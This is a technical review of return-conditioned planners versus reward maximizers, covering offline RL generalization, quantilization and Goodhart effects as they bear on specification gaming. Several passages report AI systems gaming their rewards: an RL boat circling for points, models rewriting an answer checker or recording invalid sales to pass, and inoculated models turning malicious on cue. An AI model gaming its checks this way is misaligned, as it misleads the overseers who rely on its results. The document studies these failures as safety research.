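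Q-Align DT follows moderate return requests but becomes a maximizer at extreme ones. Yang and Zhang prove that, with a fixed Q-function and logged data that covers every action, its choice approaches the action with the highest Q as the requested return grows without limit. They present this as an advantage over erratic behaviour. It also means that a user who requests a very large return gets maximization instead of conditioning, and the chosen actions will reflect any errors in Q.

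*Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (Pei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Doctor, a system that uses a value function to match a requested return rather than maximize return. Doctor generates several actions by conditioning on returns near the requested one, estimates the value of each, and takes the action whose estimate is closest to the request. If the request is 60 and the candidates are valued at 40, 58 and 75, Doctor takes the one valued at 58, while a maximizer would take the one valued at 75. When Pei and colleagues removed many high-return trajectories from the training data, Doctor stayed closer to the requested returns than other return-conditioned models did. Its accuracy depends on having a candidate near the requested value and on estimating values correctly.

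Other designs have a network set the return, as the Atari model of Lee and colleagues does. *Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient* (2025) describes two examples. Autotuned Decision Transformer gets its targets from the value estimates of an offline maximizer, and Reinformer trains a model to predict a return near the upper end of what the log supports. Both make unrealistic requests less likely, but the user can no longer ask for a particular level of performance.

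### Combining parts of different trajectories

Stitching means joining the good start of one logged trajectory to the good end of another, which can sometimes achieve a higher return than any logged trajectory reached. *Free from Bellman Completeness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) gives a two-step example in which return conditioning fails to stitch reliably.

The agent makes one choice in state s₁ and another in state s₂. In each state, action a₁ pays 0 and action a₂ pays 1, and neither choice affects what comes next. The best plan is a₂ twice, for a return of 2. The log holds two trajectories:

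- a₁ then a₂, with rewards 0 and 1 and a return of 1
- a₂ then a₁, with rewards 1 and 0 and a return of 1

Every action appears in every state in the log, but no trajectory has a return of 2. If a user requests a return of 2, Bayes' rule gives 0/0 for each action's probability in s₁. The nearest return in the log is 1, and both actions occur equally often in trajectories with that return, so a model that relies on those trajectories picks its first action at random.

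If it happens to choose a₂, it receives 1 and the remaining request drops to 1. A model that uses only the current state and request then finds a match in the log, chooses a₂ again and gets the full 2. If it starts with a₁, it can get at most 1. Its average return is therefore at most 1.5.

Q-learning works backwards from the last step. In s₂, a₂ is worth 1 and a₁ is worth 0. In s₁, a₂ is worth 1 + 1 = 2 and a₁ is worth 0 + 1 = 1. The maximizer therefore picks a₂ in both states. The training data doesn't need to include a return of 2, because Q-learning learns the reward for each step and adds up the best ones.

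Zhou and colleagues prove a more general limit for models without memory. Returns-to-go do not always reveal which step earned the reward. Suppose an agent chooses left or right twice, and two possible environments produced these logs:

| | Rewards in the environment | Logged runs | Action and return-to-go at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| First environment | Right pays 1 at step one, left pays 1 at step two | Left, left | Left with 1, then left with 1 |
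| | | Right, right | Right with 1, then right with 0 |
| Second environment | Left pays 1 at both steps | Left, right | Left with 1, then right with 0 |
| | | Right, left | Right with 1, then left with 1 |

A learner that treats each step separately gets the same records in both environments: left with 1 and right with 1 at the first step, and left with 1 and right with 0 at the second. But the best first action is to choose right in the first environment and left in the second, so any such learner loses at least half a point on average in one of them. A model given the whole trajectory could compute the rewards from the differences between consecutive returns-to-go, but as the two-step example shows, it may still have no basis for choosing an action when the requested return was not in its training data.

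Despite these results, generative models can sometimes stitch together parts of different trajectories. On a network of points, Chen and colleagues' model joined segments of different random walks, and Diffuser joined straight paths into V-shaped ones. A model can generate a new combination if it learns which steps can follow one another, but it still needs some way to favour the better combinations.

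Zhou and colleagues use this idea in MBRCSL. One network learns how the environment responds, and another imitates the logged actions state by state. Together they generate simulated trajectories. The program keeps those whose predicted return exceeds the best return in the log and trains a return-conditioned policy on them. In the two-step example, the imitator chooses each action half the time, so a quarter of the simulated trajectories would take a₂ twice. A policy trained on only those trajectories would always get a return of 2.

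One test of stitching, which means combining parts of different trajectories, used a maze where half of the training trajectories took a long detour to the goal and the other half began on the short route but stopped partway. The highest return in the training data was 71.8. The Decision Transformer averaged 57.2 and MBRCSL averaged 91.5. CQL, which can stitch in principle, averaged only 34.8, and its results varied widely between training runs.

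CQL's result shows that Q-learning in practice can fall far short of the exact calculation. Each update replaces the network's values with new targets, so the network must be able to represent those targets as well as the final answer, a condition Zhou and colleagues call Bellman completeness. They construct a family of tasks in which a return-conditioned policy needs a fixed number of hidden units, while a two-layer Q-network needs more as the number of states grows. The conditioned policy's advantage depends on the log containing the best trajectory. When Zhou and colleagues added such trajectories to the maze log, a return-conditioned network scored between 90 and 113, depending on its size, and CQL scored between 12 and 38.

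### New levels of a familiar game

The cases so far involved a new request or a new combination of steps in a familiar environment. In *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Mediratta, You and colleagues (2024) tested models in new environments. They used Procgen, a set of 16 video games in which a program generates the levels. Each model learned from a million steps of expert play on 200 levels and then played 100 new ones.

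Among the offline methods, plain behaviour cloning did best overall, on both training and new levels. The Decision Transformer beat the offline maximizers on the training levels, but did about as well or slightly worse on new ones. Online reinforcement learning beat every offline method. The table shows the average return on training levels, then on new levels, for four games.

| Game | Behaviour cloning | Transformer cloning, no return input | Decision Transformer | CQL |
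|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 9.5 → 8.3 | 9.3 → 7.7 | 9.4 → 8.1 | 8.6 → 7.2 |
| Maze | 9.0 → 4.5 | 8.1 → 4.3 | 8.7 → 3.9 | 7.3 → 3.0 |
| Miner | 12.4 → 7.9 | 11.1 → 1.5 | 11.4 → 1.5 | 7.0 → 2.2 |
| StarPilot | 20.9 → 17.7 | 14.4 → 10.9 | 14.4 → 10.7 | 26.4 → 22.4 |

In the game Miner, the Decision Transformer lost almost nine-tenths of its score on new levels. The transformer without a return input lost as much, so the requested return probably didn't cause the drop. The two transformers also scored about the same in most other games. Expert logs contain few low returns, which might explain why the return input made so little difference, but the two transformers still did about equally well when Mediratta and colleagues took half the data from a player half as good.

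The ranking varied by game. CQL was well ahead in StarPilot, a shooting game, on both training levels and new ones. When Mediratta and colleagues trained and tested on the same single level, most methods did well, and on mixed-quality data the maximizers matched or beat cloning in most games. The difficulty therefore came from learning many levels at once and generalizing to new ones.

More varied data helped every offline method tested. With the dataset fixed at a million steps, performance on new levels rose as the number of training levels increased from 200 towards 100,000. Ten times as much data from the same 200 levels made little difference.

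Offline maximizers have a similar weakness. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (Park et al., 2024) found that their poor results often come from how the policy behaves in states outside the training data, rather than from errors in familiar ones. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) describes agents trained inside a learned simulator, with an automatic curriculum that selects the most informative scenarios. These agents outscored offline reinforcement learning methods on new levels of all seven Procgen games tested.

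Mediratta and colleagues did not test a diffusion planner. Janner and colleagues did test one, Diffuser, and found that it performed as well in a maze when the goal moved, but they left the walls in place. Diffuser's maze plans consist of positions, speeds and actions, without a map, so a model trained on one maze has no input that would reveal a new wall. It could respond to the wall only after running into it and planning again. The experiment is therefore evidence that Diffuser can adapt to new goals, but it did not test new layouts or changed physics.

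### Overestimated values

An offline maximizer has a characteristic failure that can occur without an unusual request or a new level. Suppose the log shows that one action is worth 5. Nine other actions never appear in the log. Each is worth 3, but the network's estimate for each is equally likely to be 3 too high or 3 too low. The chance that at least one of the nine is estimated at 6 is 1 − (1/2)⁹, or 99.8%, so the maximizer almost always picks an overrated action and gets 3 instead of 5.

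The error also spreads, because the false 6 raises Q-learning's estimates for the states that lead there, and the learner starts choosing actions that reach them. Chen and colleagues suggest that the Decision Transformer does not need special safeguards because it does not optimize a learned value function. In this example, it would repeat the logged action, as long as the log supported the requested return.

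The common remedy for maximizers is pessimism, which means deliberately keeping value estimates at or below their true level. Too much pessimism might keep an agent from coping with new situations, but Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026) argue in *Generalization in offline RL* that the amount matters less than how it varies between situations. Their example is a two-jointed robot arm that reaches for a central target from different points on a circle. Rotating the whole scene does not change which joint movements are best, so it should not change the values either.

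If the log covers positions unevenly, pessimism lowers some values more than others and hides this symmetry. Weltevrede and colleagues prove that a mildly pessimistic value function that breaks the symmetry can do worse in new positions than an extremely pessimistic one that preserves it. In their tests, symmetric pessimism left performance in new positions close to the best possible, even when the values were off by ten times the maximum return. The theory covers an idealized network, but it suggests that uneven data can harm a maximizer even when its values are suitably pessimistic.

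### Right skills, wrong goal

A reward maximizer can also remain competent in a new situation while pursuing the wrong goal, which is called goal misgeneralization. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) with CoinRun, a game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the right, often without collecting the coin.

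The reward was correct, since it always came from the coin. But in training, running to the end and seeking the coin earned the same reward, so the reward didn't favour either goal. An agent that fails this way can do more harm than one that gets stuck, because it keeps its skills.

Mediratta and colleagues tested the Decision Transformer on new CoinRun levels from the same generator, with the coin in its usual place, so it would have scored 8.1 whichever goal it had learned. Researchers do not appear to have run the moved-coin experiment on return-conditioned transformers or diffusion planners.

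Conditioning on return probably would not solve the problem. In a log of ordinary CoinRun play, every successful run both touches the coin and reaches the right end. Requesting the highest return selects these runs, and they do not show which of the two earned the reward. A model that takes a goal state as input might do better if the user could specify the coin's new location, since the log lacks that information. The model would still need to have learned how to act on such a goal.

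A return-conditioned model could behave differently from a reward maximizer after it passes the coin. It would reach the end of the level without having earned any of the requested return, which never happens in successful logged runs. Its training doesn't determine whether it would then turn back, stop or keep pressing right.

### Safer, or only different?

Return-conditioned models have one safety advantage outside their training data. A maximizer searches for high estimates, so it tends to find the actions whose value it most overestimates. A network that predicts logged actions also makes mistakes, but it does not choose actions for their high estimates, so its errors are less likely to add up to what looks like a deliberate strategy for exploiting a flaw.

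The resulting behaviour can still be unsafe despite that advantage. The performance of Nguyen and colleagues' runner dropped to the level of random actions, which could make a real robot fall. The plain Decision Transformer often falls back on familiar behaviour instead, but that behaviour is only as safe as the people or programs that produced the log, and it may not suit a new situation. The user also couldn't tell from an ordinary-looking action that the model had stopped following the request.

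This matters most when the request is a safety limit. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines the constrained decision transformer, which takes one target for reward and another for safety cost, a running total of harm or risk. A user would normally set the reward target to the highest logged reward and the cost target to the maximum allowed. On some tasks the trained models exceeded the cost limit, on others they were far too cautious, and on some they did both at different settings. The cost target did not reliably control the model's safety cost, so a user would have to test the model to find out what it would do.

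The evidence therefore supports the claim that return-conditioned planners behave differently from reward maximizers more than the claim that they are safer. Conditioned models don't systematically search for actions whose value is overestimated, but they can collapse, ignore the requested return or miss a combination that a maximizer would find. Methods that correct these faults often add a value function, and how they use it affects how closely they resemble maximizers. Doctor looks for a value that matches the requested return, so it still differs somewhat from a maximizer, while Q-Align DT loses that difference when the requested return is large enough.

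## Does conditioning on a flawed reward lead to less specification gaming?

The boat in Coast Runners circled for points because circling earned the most reward. A model that imitates high-scoring races would probably circle only if boats in its training data had circled. In 2022 the AI safety researcher Sam Marks argued on similar grounds that agents built from generative models, which learn to produce data like their training data, should be safer than agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning.

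Marks compared the problem to getting a picture of a cat. Adjusting an image's pixels to maximize a classifier's "cat" output produces a jumble of whiskers, ears and fur that doesn't look like a cat. A model trained on captioned photographs will produce a normal-looking cat when asked for an image with the caption "cat". Marks argued that an agent that maximizes a reward function will similarly tend to produce something strange, whereas people want a normal outcome that also scores well.

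Part of the argument is that recorded human behaviour reflects values that the reward leaves out. If nobody in the log knocked over a vase, a model trained on it is unlikely to knock one over, even if vases don't affect the score. The same could apply to the cleaning robot from Skalse and colleagues, whose proxy reward counts only a clean attic. Suppose nine in ten people who cleaned the attic also cleaned the bedroom and the kitchen. A model conditioned on a clean attic would then clean all three rooms nine times in ten, while a maximizer gets no reward for cleaning the other two.

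An imitator is also unlikely to try anything new, including new ways to game the reward, deceive people or avoid being switched off. Skalse and colleagues cite a reinforcement learning agent that made HalfCheetah, a simulated runner, cartwheel and scored so far above earlier agents that it broke the simulator. A model trained on logs of ordinary running would be very unlikely to discover cartwheeling.

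Marks acknowledged that unfamiliar inputs might still produce novel behaviour, and that good and bad behaviour might differ only slightly. The argument also assumes that people produced the log. Many of the logs in earlier experiments came from reinforcement learning agents, and if such an agent had found an exploit, its log could contain many examples of it.

### An exploit in one run in a hundred

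Suppose 1% of the runs in a log exploit a flaw in the score and the rest are honest. Of the exploits, 90% reach the top score, compared with 2% of the honest runs. If a user requests the top score, Bayes' rule gives

P(exploit | top score) = (0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.02) = 31%

The conditioned model exploits the flaw 31 times as often as the people in the log did. A maximizer would exploit it every time, because doing so reaches the top score far more often than honest play does.

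Now suppose the user requests a middling score, which 5% of the exploits and 40% of the honest runs received. The chance of an exploit falls to about 0.13%, roughly an eighth of the rate in the log. This works because the user requests exactly that score. If the user asked for a middling score or better, the top-scoring exploits would also count, and the chance would be 2.2%.

The risk of requesting the top score depends heavily on the details. Each row of the table changes one thing in the original example.

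| Change to the example | Chance of an exploit when requesting the top score |
|---|---|
| No change | 31% |
| 20% of honest runs reach the top score | 4.3% |
| 0.1% of honest runs reach the top score | 90% |
| Exploits are 0.01% of the log | 0.45% |
| Guidance weight of 2 | 95% |

When honest runs almost never reach the requested score, most of the runs that do reach it are exploits, even though exploits are rare overall. An ambitious request is therefore risky even when the log contains few exploits. Strong guidance also favors exploits. A guidance weight of 2 squares each success rate, which raises the advantage of exploits from a factor of 45 to about 2,000.

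A developer who can recognize some of the exploits can reduce the risk by removing them. If a detector catches 80% of them without flagging any honest runs, deleting the flagged runs lowers the chance of an exploit from 31% to 8%. Requesting a high score still favours the exploits the detector misses.

### Quantilizers and their bound

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015) describes the quantilizer, a design by Jessica Taylor that limits how much selection can increase harm. A quantilizer picks at random from the best-scoring fraction q of a trusted base distribution of actions. With q = 0.1, it picks from the top 10%. With q = 1, it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches 0, it approaches a maximizer restricted to actions in that distribution.

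The limit on harm follows from the 1/q cap on how far any action's probability can rise. If D(a) is the probability of action a in the base distribution and Q(a) is its probability under the quantilizer, then

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

If harm(a) is the damage an action does, and is never negative, multiplying both sides by it and adding up over all actions gives

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the base distribution

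Suppose people doing a task cause an average of $50 in damage that the score doesn't measure. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 then causes at most $500 on average, and one with q = 0.01 causes at most $5,000. A maximizer has no such limit, because it may choose an action that people would almost never take.

Requesting the top score in the log of exploits amounts to quantilizing. Since 2.88% of all runs reached that score, q is 0.0288 and 1/q is about 35, so the chance of an exploit can be at most 35%, and it is actually 31%. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would exploit the flaw in 9% to 10% of its runs. Marks noted that a return-conditioned model becomes a quantilizer if its user requests a score within the range already observed, for example in the top 5%. Marks thought this safer than reward tilting, which can make an unusual action very likely if its reward is large enough.

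Taylor also proved that no other strategy offers a better guarantee against harm that the score doesn't measure, and Ryan Carey restates this result in *when to use quantilization*. If a strategy makes some action more than 1/q times as likely as the base distribution does, all the harm might come from that action.

The guarantee requires that the score omit only harms. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, splits an action's true value into the score U and a hidden part I, which may be positive or negative. Suppose the hidden part averages at least −k in the demonstrations and never exceeds c, where c is zero or more. The true value of a quantilizer's actions is then, on average, at least

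average U − k/q − c(1 − q)/q

If c is 0, k is 1 and q is 0.1, the hidden loss is at most 10 points. But suppose half of the demonstrations have a hidden value of +100 and the other half −100. The average is 0, yet the top half by score might all be worth −100. Carey proves that when the hidden part has a lower limit but no upper one, the best guarantee comes from pure imitation or pure maximization. With neither limit, only imitation has a guarantee.

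Quantilizing also works poorly in repeated games, according to MIRI's account of Taylor's results. If an agent picks from the top tenth of actions at each of ten steps, it can make a particular sequence of actions up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as in the base distribution. Conditioning once on the return of a whole trajectory avoids this multiplication, though the increase can still be large if that return is rare.

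### Do power and danger rise together?

In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Adam Jermyn agrees that conditioning a generative model is a natural way to build a quantilizer, but doubts that it makes the model much more useful for alignment. To get better results, the user has to lower q, which moves the system away from the behaviour that made the base distribution trustworthy. Jermyn's example is a model that learned from human writing and is prompted to act as a good and extremely capable person, such as a biologist. A single sample gives roughly what such a person would do. The best of many samples might come from a biologist more capable than anyone alive, or from a deceptive AI pretending to be one.

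On this view, a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model to the extent that it is more powerful. It also takes a lot of computing power, since finding an answer in the top 1% requires about 100 samples and provides only log₂ 100, or about 6.6, bits of selection. Jermyn suspects that training a bigger model for longer would give more capability for the same computing power.

One reply to Jermyn was that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that do not start from a generative model, not safer than the generative model itself. They can be safer than such systems when the training data is safe and the task requires little filtering. Another was that unsafe behaviour already in the training data is a bigger worry than the trade-off between filtering and safety.

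Another reader pointed out that the guarantee relies on a limit to how much hidden harm an action can do, and Jermyn doubted that useful limits exist. The 1/q bound is relative to the average harm of the base distribution, so it helps only if that average is small. If one person in a million would cause a loss of $10 billion, the average harm is $10,000 per task, and a few thousand sample runs would probably not reveal it.

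Marks suggested raising a model's performance gradually by training it on its own output. Jermyn thought this was better than asking for superhuman results directly, but still not very reassuring.

Requesting the middling score made exploits rarer than they were in the log. If most honest runs score lower than that, the request also improves performance, so more power does not always bring more danger. Jermyn's objection applies when exploits reach the requested score more often than honest runs do, which becomes more likely as the requested score rises.

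### When the score is true value plus error

A flawed score may overrate some runs and underrate others without having a single identifiable exploit. Selecting for a high score then favours the overrated runs. This is a version of Goodhart's law, the saying that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa, 2023) studies the simplest case, in which the proxy score is U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is an independent error. It models optimization as conditioning on a high U, so its results apply quite directly to a system conditioned on a high score.

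Suppose V and X both follow normal distributions, the familiar bell curve. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the average true value for a score of u:

E[V | U = u] = E[V] + (u − E[U]) × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. If V and X have equal variances, the fraction is 1/2. A run that scores 6 points above average can then be expected to be 3 points better than average, with the other 3 points due to error. If the error's standard deviation is twice that of the true value, the fraction falls to 1/5. Selecting for a higher score still raises the expected true value, though by less than it raises the score.

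The result changes when large errors are not much rarer than small ones. The table compares two kinds of error. In both cases, the true value is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In the middle column, the error has the same distribution as the true value. In the right column, the error is 100 in one run out of 1,000 and 0 in the rest.

| Minimum score requested | Average true value, normal error | Average true value, rare large error |
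|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

At first, the score with rare large errors works better because it is exact in almost every run. But only about 3 runs in 100,000 have a true value above 4, while 100 in 100,000 have a large error. Almost every run that scores at least 4 is therefore an ordinary run with a large error, so selecting for scores that high barely raises the true value.

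The same thing happens with heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls off more slowly than any exponential as the error grows. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the error has a slightly stronger version of this property, and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of the true value, then

E[V | U ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞

In the limit, demanding a higher score can be no better than not selecting at all. The opposite is provably true when the error is independent of the true value and its tail falls off fast enough, as a normal distribution's does. In that case, if the true value has no upper limit, it rises without limit as the user demands a higher score.

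Maximizers have the same problem, even with a KL penalty that keeps them close to a base policy. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from it. Such a policy occasionally produces an output with an enormous error in its proxy reward and otherwise behaves normally. If the true value is light-tailed, its average under such a policy is barely higher than under the base policy. Whether strong selection helps can therefore depend more on how heavy-tailed the error is than on whether the system conditions or maximizes.

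Where these results show that selection helps, they assume that the error is independent of the true value. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the error averages zero at every true value, so the score is unbiased, but only runs with a true value between −1 and 1 have any error. Very high scores then come almost entirely from these mediocre runs, and the average true value of the selected runs falls back to 0 even though the errors are light-tailed.

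A reviewer of Thomas and Kwa's post considered independence implausible in most real cases. A proxy usually works well in the ordinary situations it was based on and fails elsewhere. For example, a smile on a human-looking face ordinarily indicates a happy person, but not in a world full of lifelike dolls. This criticism supports Marks's argument, because a conditioned planner that stays close to its data would mostly stay in the situations where the proxy works.

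### Selection and reinforcement learning on the same score

Gao and colleagues compared a selection method with a reward maximizer on the same flawed score. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, had it label pairs of answers, and trained smaller proxy models on those labels. They then optimized a language model's answers against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

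The selection method was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. This makes any answer at most n times as likely as it would be without selection, the same limit as for a quantilizer with q = 1/n. The maximizer was proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard policy-gradient method, run mostly without a KL penalty.

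With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell as optimization against the proxy continued. If d is the square root of the KL distance from the original model, Gao and colleagues found that the gold scores roughly followed

best-of-n: d (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: d (α − β log d)

where the constants α and β differ between the two methods. The best-of-n formula peaks at d = α/(2β), after which further selection lowers the gold score.

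Reinforcement learning moved much further from the original model to achieve the same improvement, but this did not make it clearly worse. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues compared them by proxy score instead of by distance from the original model. Reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores but reached a higher peak gold score.

This is evidence that selecting from a model's normal output isn't enough to prevent overoptimization. The number of answers sampled, n, still limits the selection pressure, but Gao and colleagues went as high as 60,000 in one experiment, which amounts to keeping the best 0.002% of answers. Conditioning a model on a score from the top 5% of its data applies far less pressure.

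The decline also suggests that the errors were not independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues measured two open reward models and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed. In one test, the scores for 16,000 sequences written by a chat model were approximately normal. If the errors had been light-tailed and independent of quality, the true value would have kept rising, so the researchers suspect that answers with high errors also tend to be worse.

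Better data raises the point at which selection stops helping, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the best achievable gain grows roughly with

√( min( log M, K ) )

where M is the number of pairwise comparisons in the score's training data and K is the permitted KL distance from the original model. A large reward model, rather than people, made the comparisons. Beyond a K of about log M, more optimization risks exploiting errors in the score. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000, the range in their experiments, raises √(log M) by only 40%. They found the same pattern for best-of-n and for reward tilting, so the limit came from the data behind the score rather than from the way they selected answers.

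### The closest thing to a direct test

Marks proposed training generative agents and ordinary reinforcement learning agents on the same flawed rewards and checking whether they exploit the flaws. One environment Marks suggested was a small grid world in which an agent should water tomatoes but can also score by putting a bucket on its head. Researchers do not appear to have published this comparison for decision transformers or diffusion planners.

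Carey had already run a similar experiment in 2019, with quantilizers instead of return-conditioned models. To build each one, Carey trained a network to imitate only the demonstrations with the highest proxy scores. Carey compared these quantilizers with networks that imitated all the demonstrations and with agents that maximized the proxy, in three altered games:

- In Mountain Car, the driver should reach a finish line quickly, but the proxy rewards being far to the right. The maximizer parked on the right-hand hill.
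- In Hopper, a one-legged robot should stay up and move forward, but the proxy rewards leaning forward. The maximizer leaned until it fell over.
- In Video Pinball, the proxy is the game's own score. The maximizer trapped the ball between two bumpers and let it bounce there indefinitely, which the true reward penalized.

All three maximizers earned a high proxy reward but a low true reward, and the quantilizers beat them on the true reward in every game. But the quantilizers did not consistently beat plain imitation. In Hopper, the version that imitated only the top 1% of demonstrations did much better than plain imitation, while less selective versions did about as well as it. In the other two games, the quantilizers did somewhat worse.

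Much of the protection therefore came from imitating people, and selecting for the proxy sometimes reduced it. Hopper may have been the exception because demonstrations with more forward lean also tended to go better. The Video Pinball log had only 380 games, so a strict filter would have left very few to learn from. The experiments used small networks and simple games, and none of the models took a requested score as input.

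### Labelling text as good or bad

Researchers have applied return conditioning to language models by labelling text by quality. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained small models from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens of text or computer code. An automatic scorer rated each sentence or line, and a program placed a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it, depending on whether the rating passed a threshold. To generate text, the user starts with the "good" marker. The researchers compare the method to a Decision Transformer, with the marker serving as the requested return.

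In one task, the scorer was a classifier that estimates how likely a passage is to be offensive. The model's output had an average score of 0.0141 after ordinary training and 0.0011 after conditional training. The other two tasks were to avoid personal information and to follow a style guide for code. Only conditional training was among the best compromises between good ratings and general ability on all three tasks. The other methods tested included deleting low-rated text and two ways of giving more weight to high-rated text. With conditional training, the model could learn from low-rated text, including its grammar and facts, without reproducing it by default.

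The result does not show whether conditional training reduces specification gaming, because Korbak and colleagues evaluated the trained models with the same scorers that had labeled the training data. If a classifier wrongly rated some kind of offensive text as harmless, that text would have carried the "good" marker in training, and the final evaluation would also have missed it.

### Changing the prompt during training

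More recent work conditions on a description of the task instead of a score. In inoculation prompting, developers train the model with an instruction in the prompt that requests or permits an unwanted behaviour, then remove the instruction at deployment. The model learns to associate the behaviour with the instruction, so it is less likely to behave that way without the instruction.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) tested this on models trained by reinforcement learning to solve number puzzles. The models could cheat by rewriting the program that checked their answers, and the training prompt told them about this loophole. Two models cheated in nearly 100% of cases when the prompt mentioned the loophole, but almost never without that instruction. Training maximized an equally flawed reward throughout, yet whether the resulting policy cheated depended on the prompt.

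Recontextualization, which Azarbal and colleagues introduced in 2025, also changes the prompt. The model answers a prompt that discourages gaming, and is then trained on that answer as if it had responded to a prompt that permits gaming. This teaches the model to behave well even when its instructions would let it cheat.

Inoculated models can still produce the unwanted behaviour when prompted. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) trained models on insecure code, which can make a language model behave maliciously in unrelated conversations. Inoculated models behaved normally by default, but telling them "You are evil" brought the malicious behaviour back. Instructions to write either insecure or secure code had some of the same effect. Similarly, a return-conditioned model that has learned an exploit may behave honestly at one requested score but use the exploit when a user asks for a higher one.

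Later results have been less encouraging than those from the number puzzles. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reviews work by Wong and colleagues that found inoculation only partly protected against reward hacking in reinforcement learning. Another study attributes part of the effect to training with a fixed prompt, whatever its content. Even so, Anthropic has reported using inoculation in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

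*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) is closer to requesting a return. It labels each training example with the kind of evaluation behind its feedback, so a developer can later request behaviour suited to a stricter evaluation than most of the training used. With a flawed reward, this might be more useful than requesting a higher score, since a higher score from a weak evaluator may only mean more gaming. So far, two small proof-of-concept experiments support the method.

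### What reinforcement learning does to reasoning models

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) measures how further reward maximization changes a language model's behaviour. It introduces eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its developers or users would not want. In one, the model has to summarize several articles, but one file is empty, and the grading program checks only that every answer has the right format. In another, the model can reach a sales quota only by recording invalid sales.

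They compared four pairs of models. The second model in each pair was the first after further training, which included reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. In every pair, the second model gamed its task more often, with relative increases from 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in coding settings and 43% in the others. Much of the reinforcement learning had used maths and coding problems, which may explain why coding changed most.

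The comparison supports Marks's view that reward maximization adds to specification gaming, but the models differed in other ways too. Some of the earlier models struggled to make progress on the more complicated tasks, so they could not have exploited those tasks even if they had a tendency to. Earlier models also gamed some tasks before the additional training. None of the pairs included a model trained to produce a requested score, so we can't tell how much gaming such a model would have learned from the same tasks.

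## When does guidance exploit errors in the model that scores plans?

A planner can exploit a flawed reward, but it can also fail when the reward is correct. Diffuser guides its plans with a second network's prediction of the return, and strong guidance can exploit that network's errors.

### From faulty simulators to faulty scorers

Janner and colleagues designed Diffuser to avoid an older version of this problem, in which a planner exploits errors in its learned model of the environment. For example, a learned model of a maze might be correct except for one short stretch of wall, which it marks as open. A robot wandering at random would seldom reach that stretch. But if the shortest route to the goal appears to run through it, a planner that searches well will find that route and send the robot into the wall. Because better search makes this failure more likely, many planners with learned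 models used simple methods, such as trying random action sequences and keeping the best.

Diffuser instead samples plans from a distribution learned from logged trajectories. No robot in the logs passed through a wall, so plans in which one does should be rare, and without guidance the sampler doesn't search for them.

Guidance reintroduces a search for plans with high predicted return. It aims to multiply each plan's probability by exp(w × J), where J is the predicted return and w is the guidance strength. The network that predicts returns learned from the same log, so its estimates can be far off for plans unlike those in the log. Suppose that before guidance, a plan through a wall is a millionth as likely as a sound plan, but its J is 5 points higher. With w = 1, guidance multiplies its odds by e⁵, or about 148, and it remains very rare. With w = 3, the factor is e¹⁵, or about 3.3 million,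 and the planner picks the impossible plan about three times in four.

### Guidance as an adversarial attack

An adversarial attack makes a small, calculated change to an input so that a neural network misjudges it. The most common attacks use the network's own gradient to find the change. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, pointed out that classifier guidance can be seen as such an attack, because it moves the sample along a classifier's gradient. Since some standard measures of image quality also rely on classifiers, they asked whether guided models scored well on them partly because guidance was fooling classifiers.

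*NatADiff* (2025) deliberately uses the same mechanism to generate images that classifiers get wrong. Stronger guidance caused more misclassifications but made the images less varied, and too much guidance made them less realistic.

The risk depends on how the scorer was trained. *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance* (2024) proves that guidance is more sensitive to adversarial gradients when it uses an existing network rather than one trained on noisy samples. Diffuser's return predictor is trained on noisy plans, which should reduce the risk. Another remedy is to train the scorer on adversarially perturbed inputs. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) explains that following the gradient of a classifier trained this way adds features that people would recognize as belonging to the requested class.

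Decision Diffuser uses classifier-free guidance, which follows the difference between two noise predictions and so has no separate scorer whose errors it could exploit. Ho and Salimans note that this difference is not in general the gradient of any classifier. Guidance can still push samples too far, though. In their example with three classes of data, stronger guidance moved samples of each class further from the other two and concentrated them in a smaller region.

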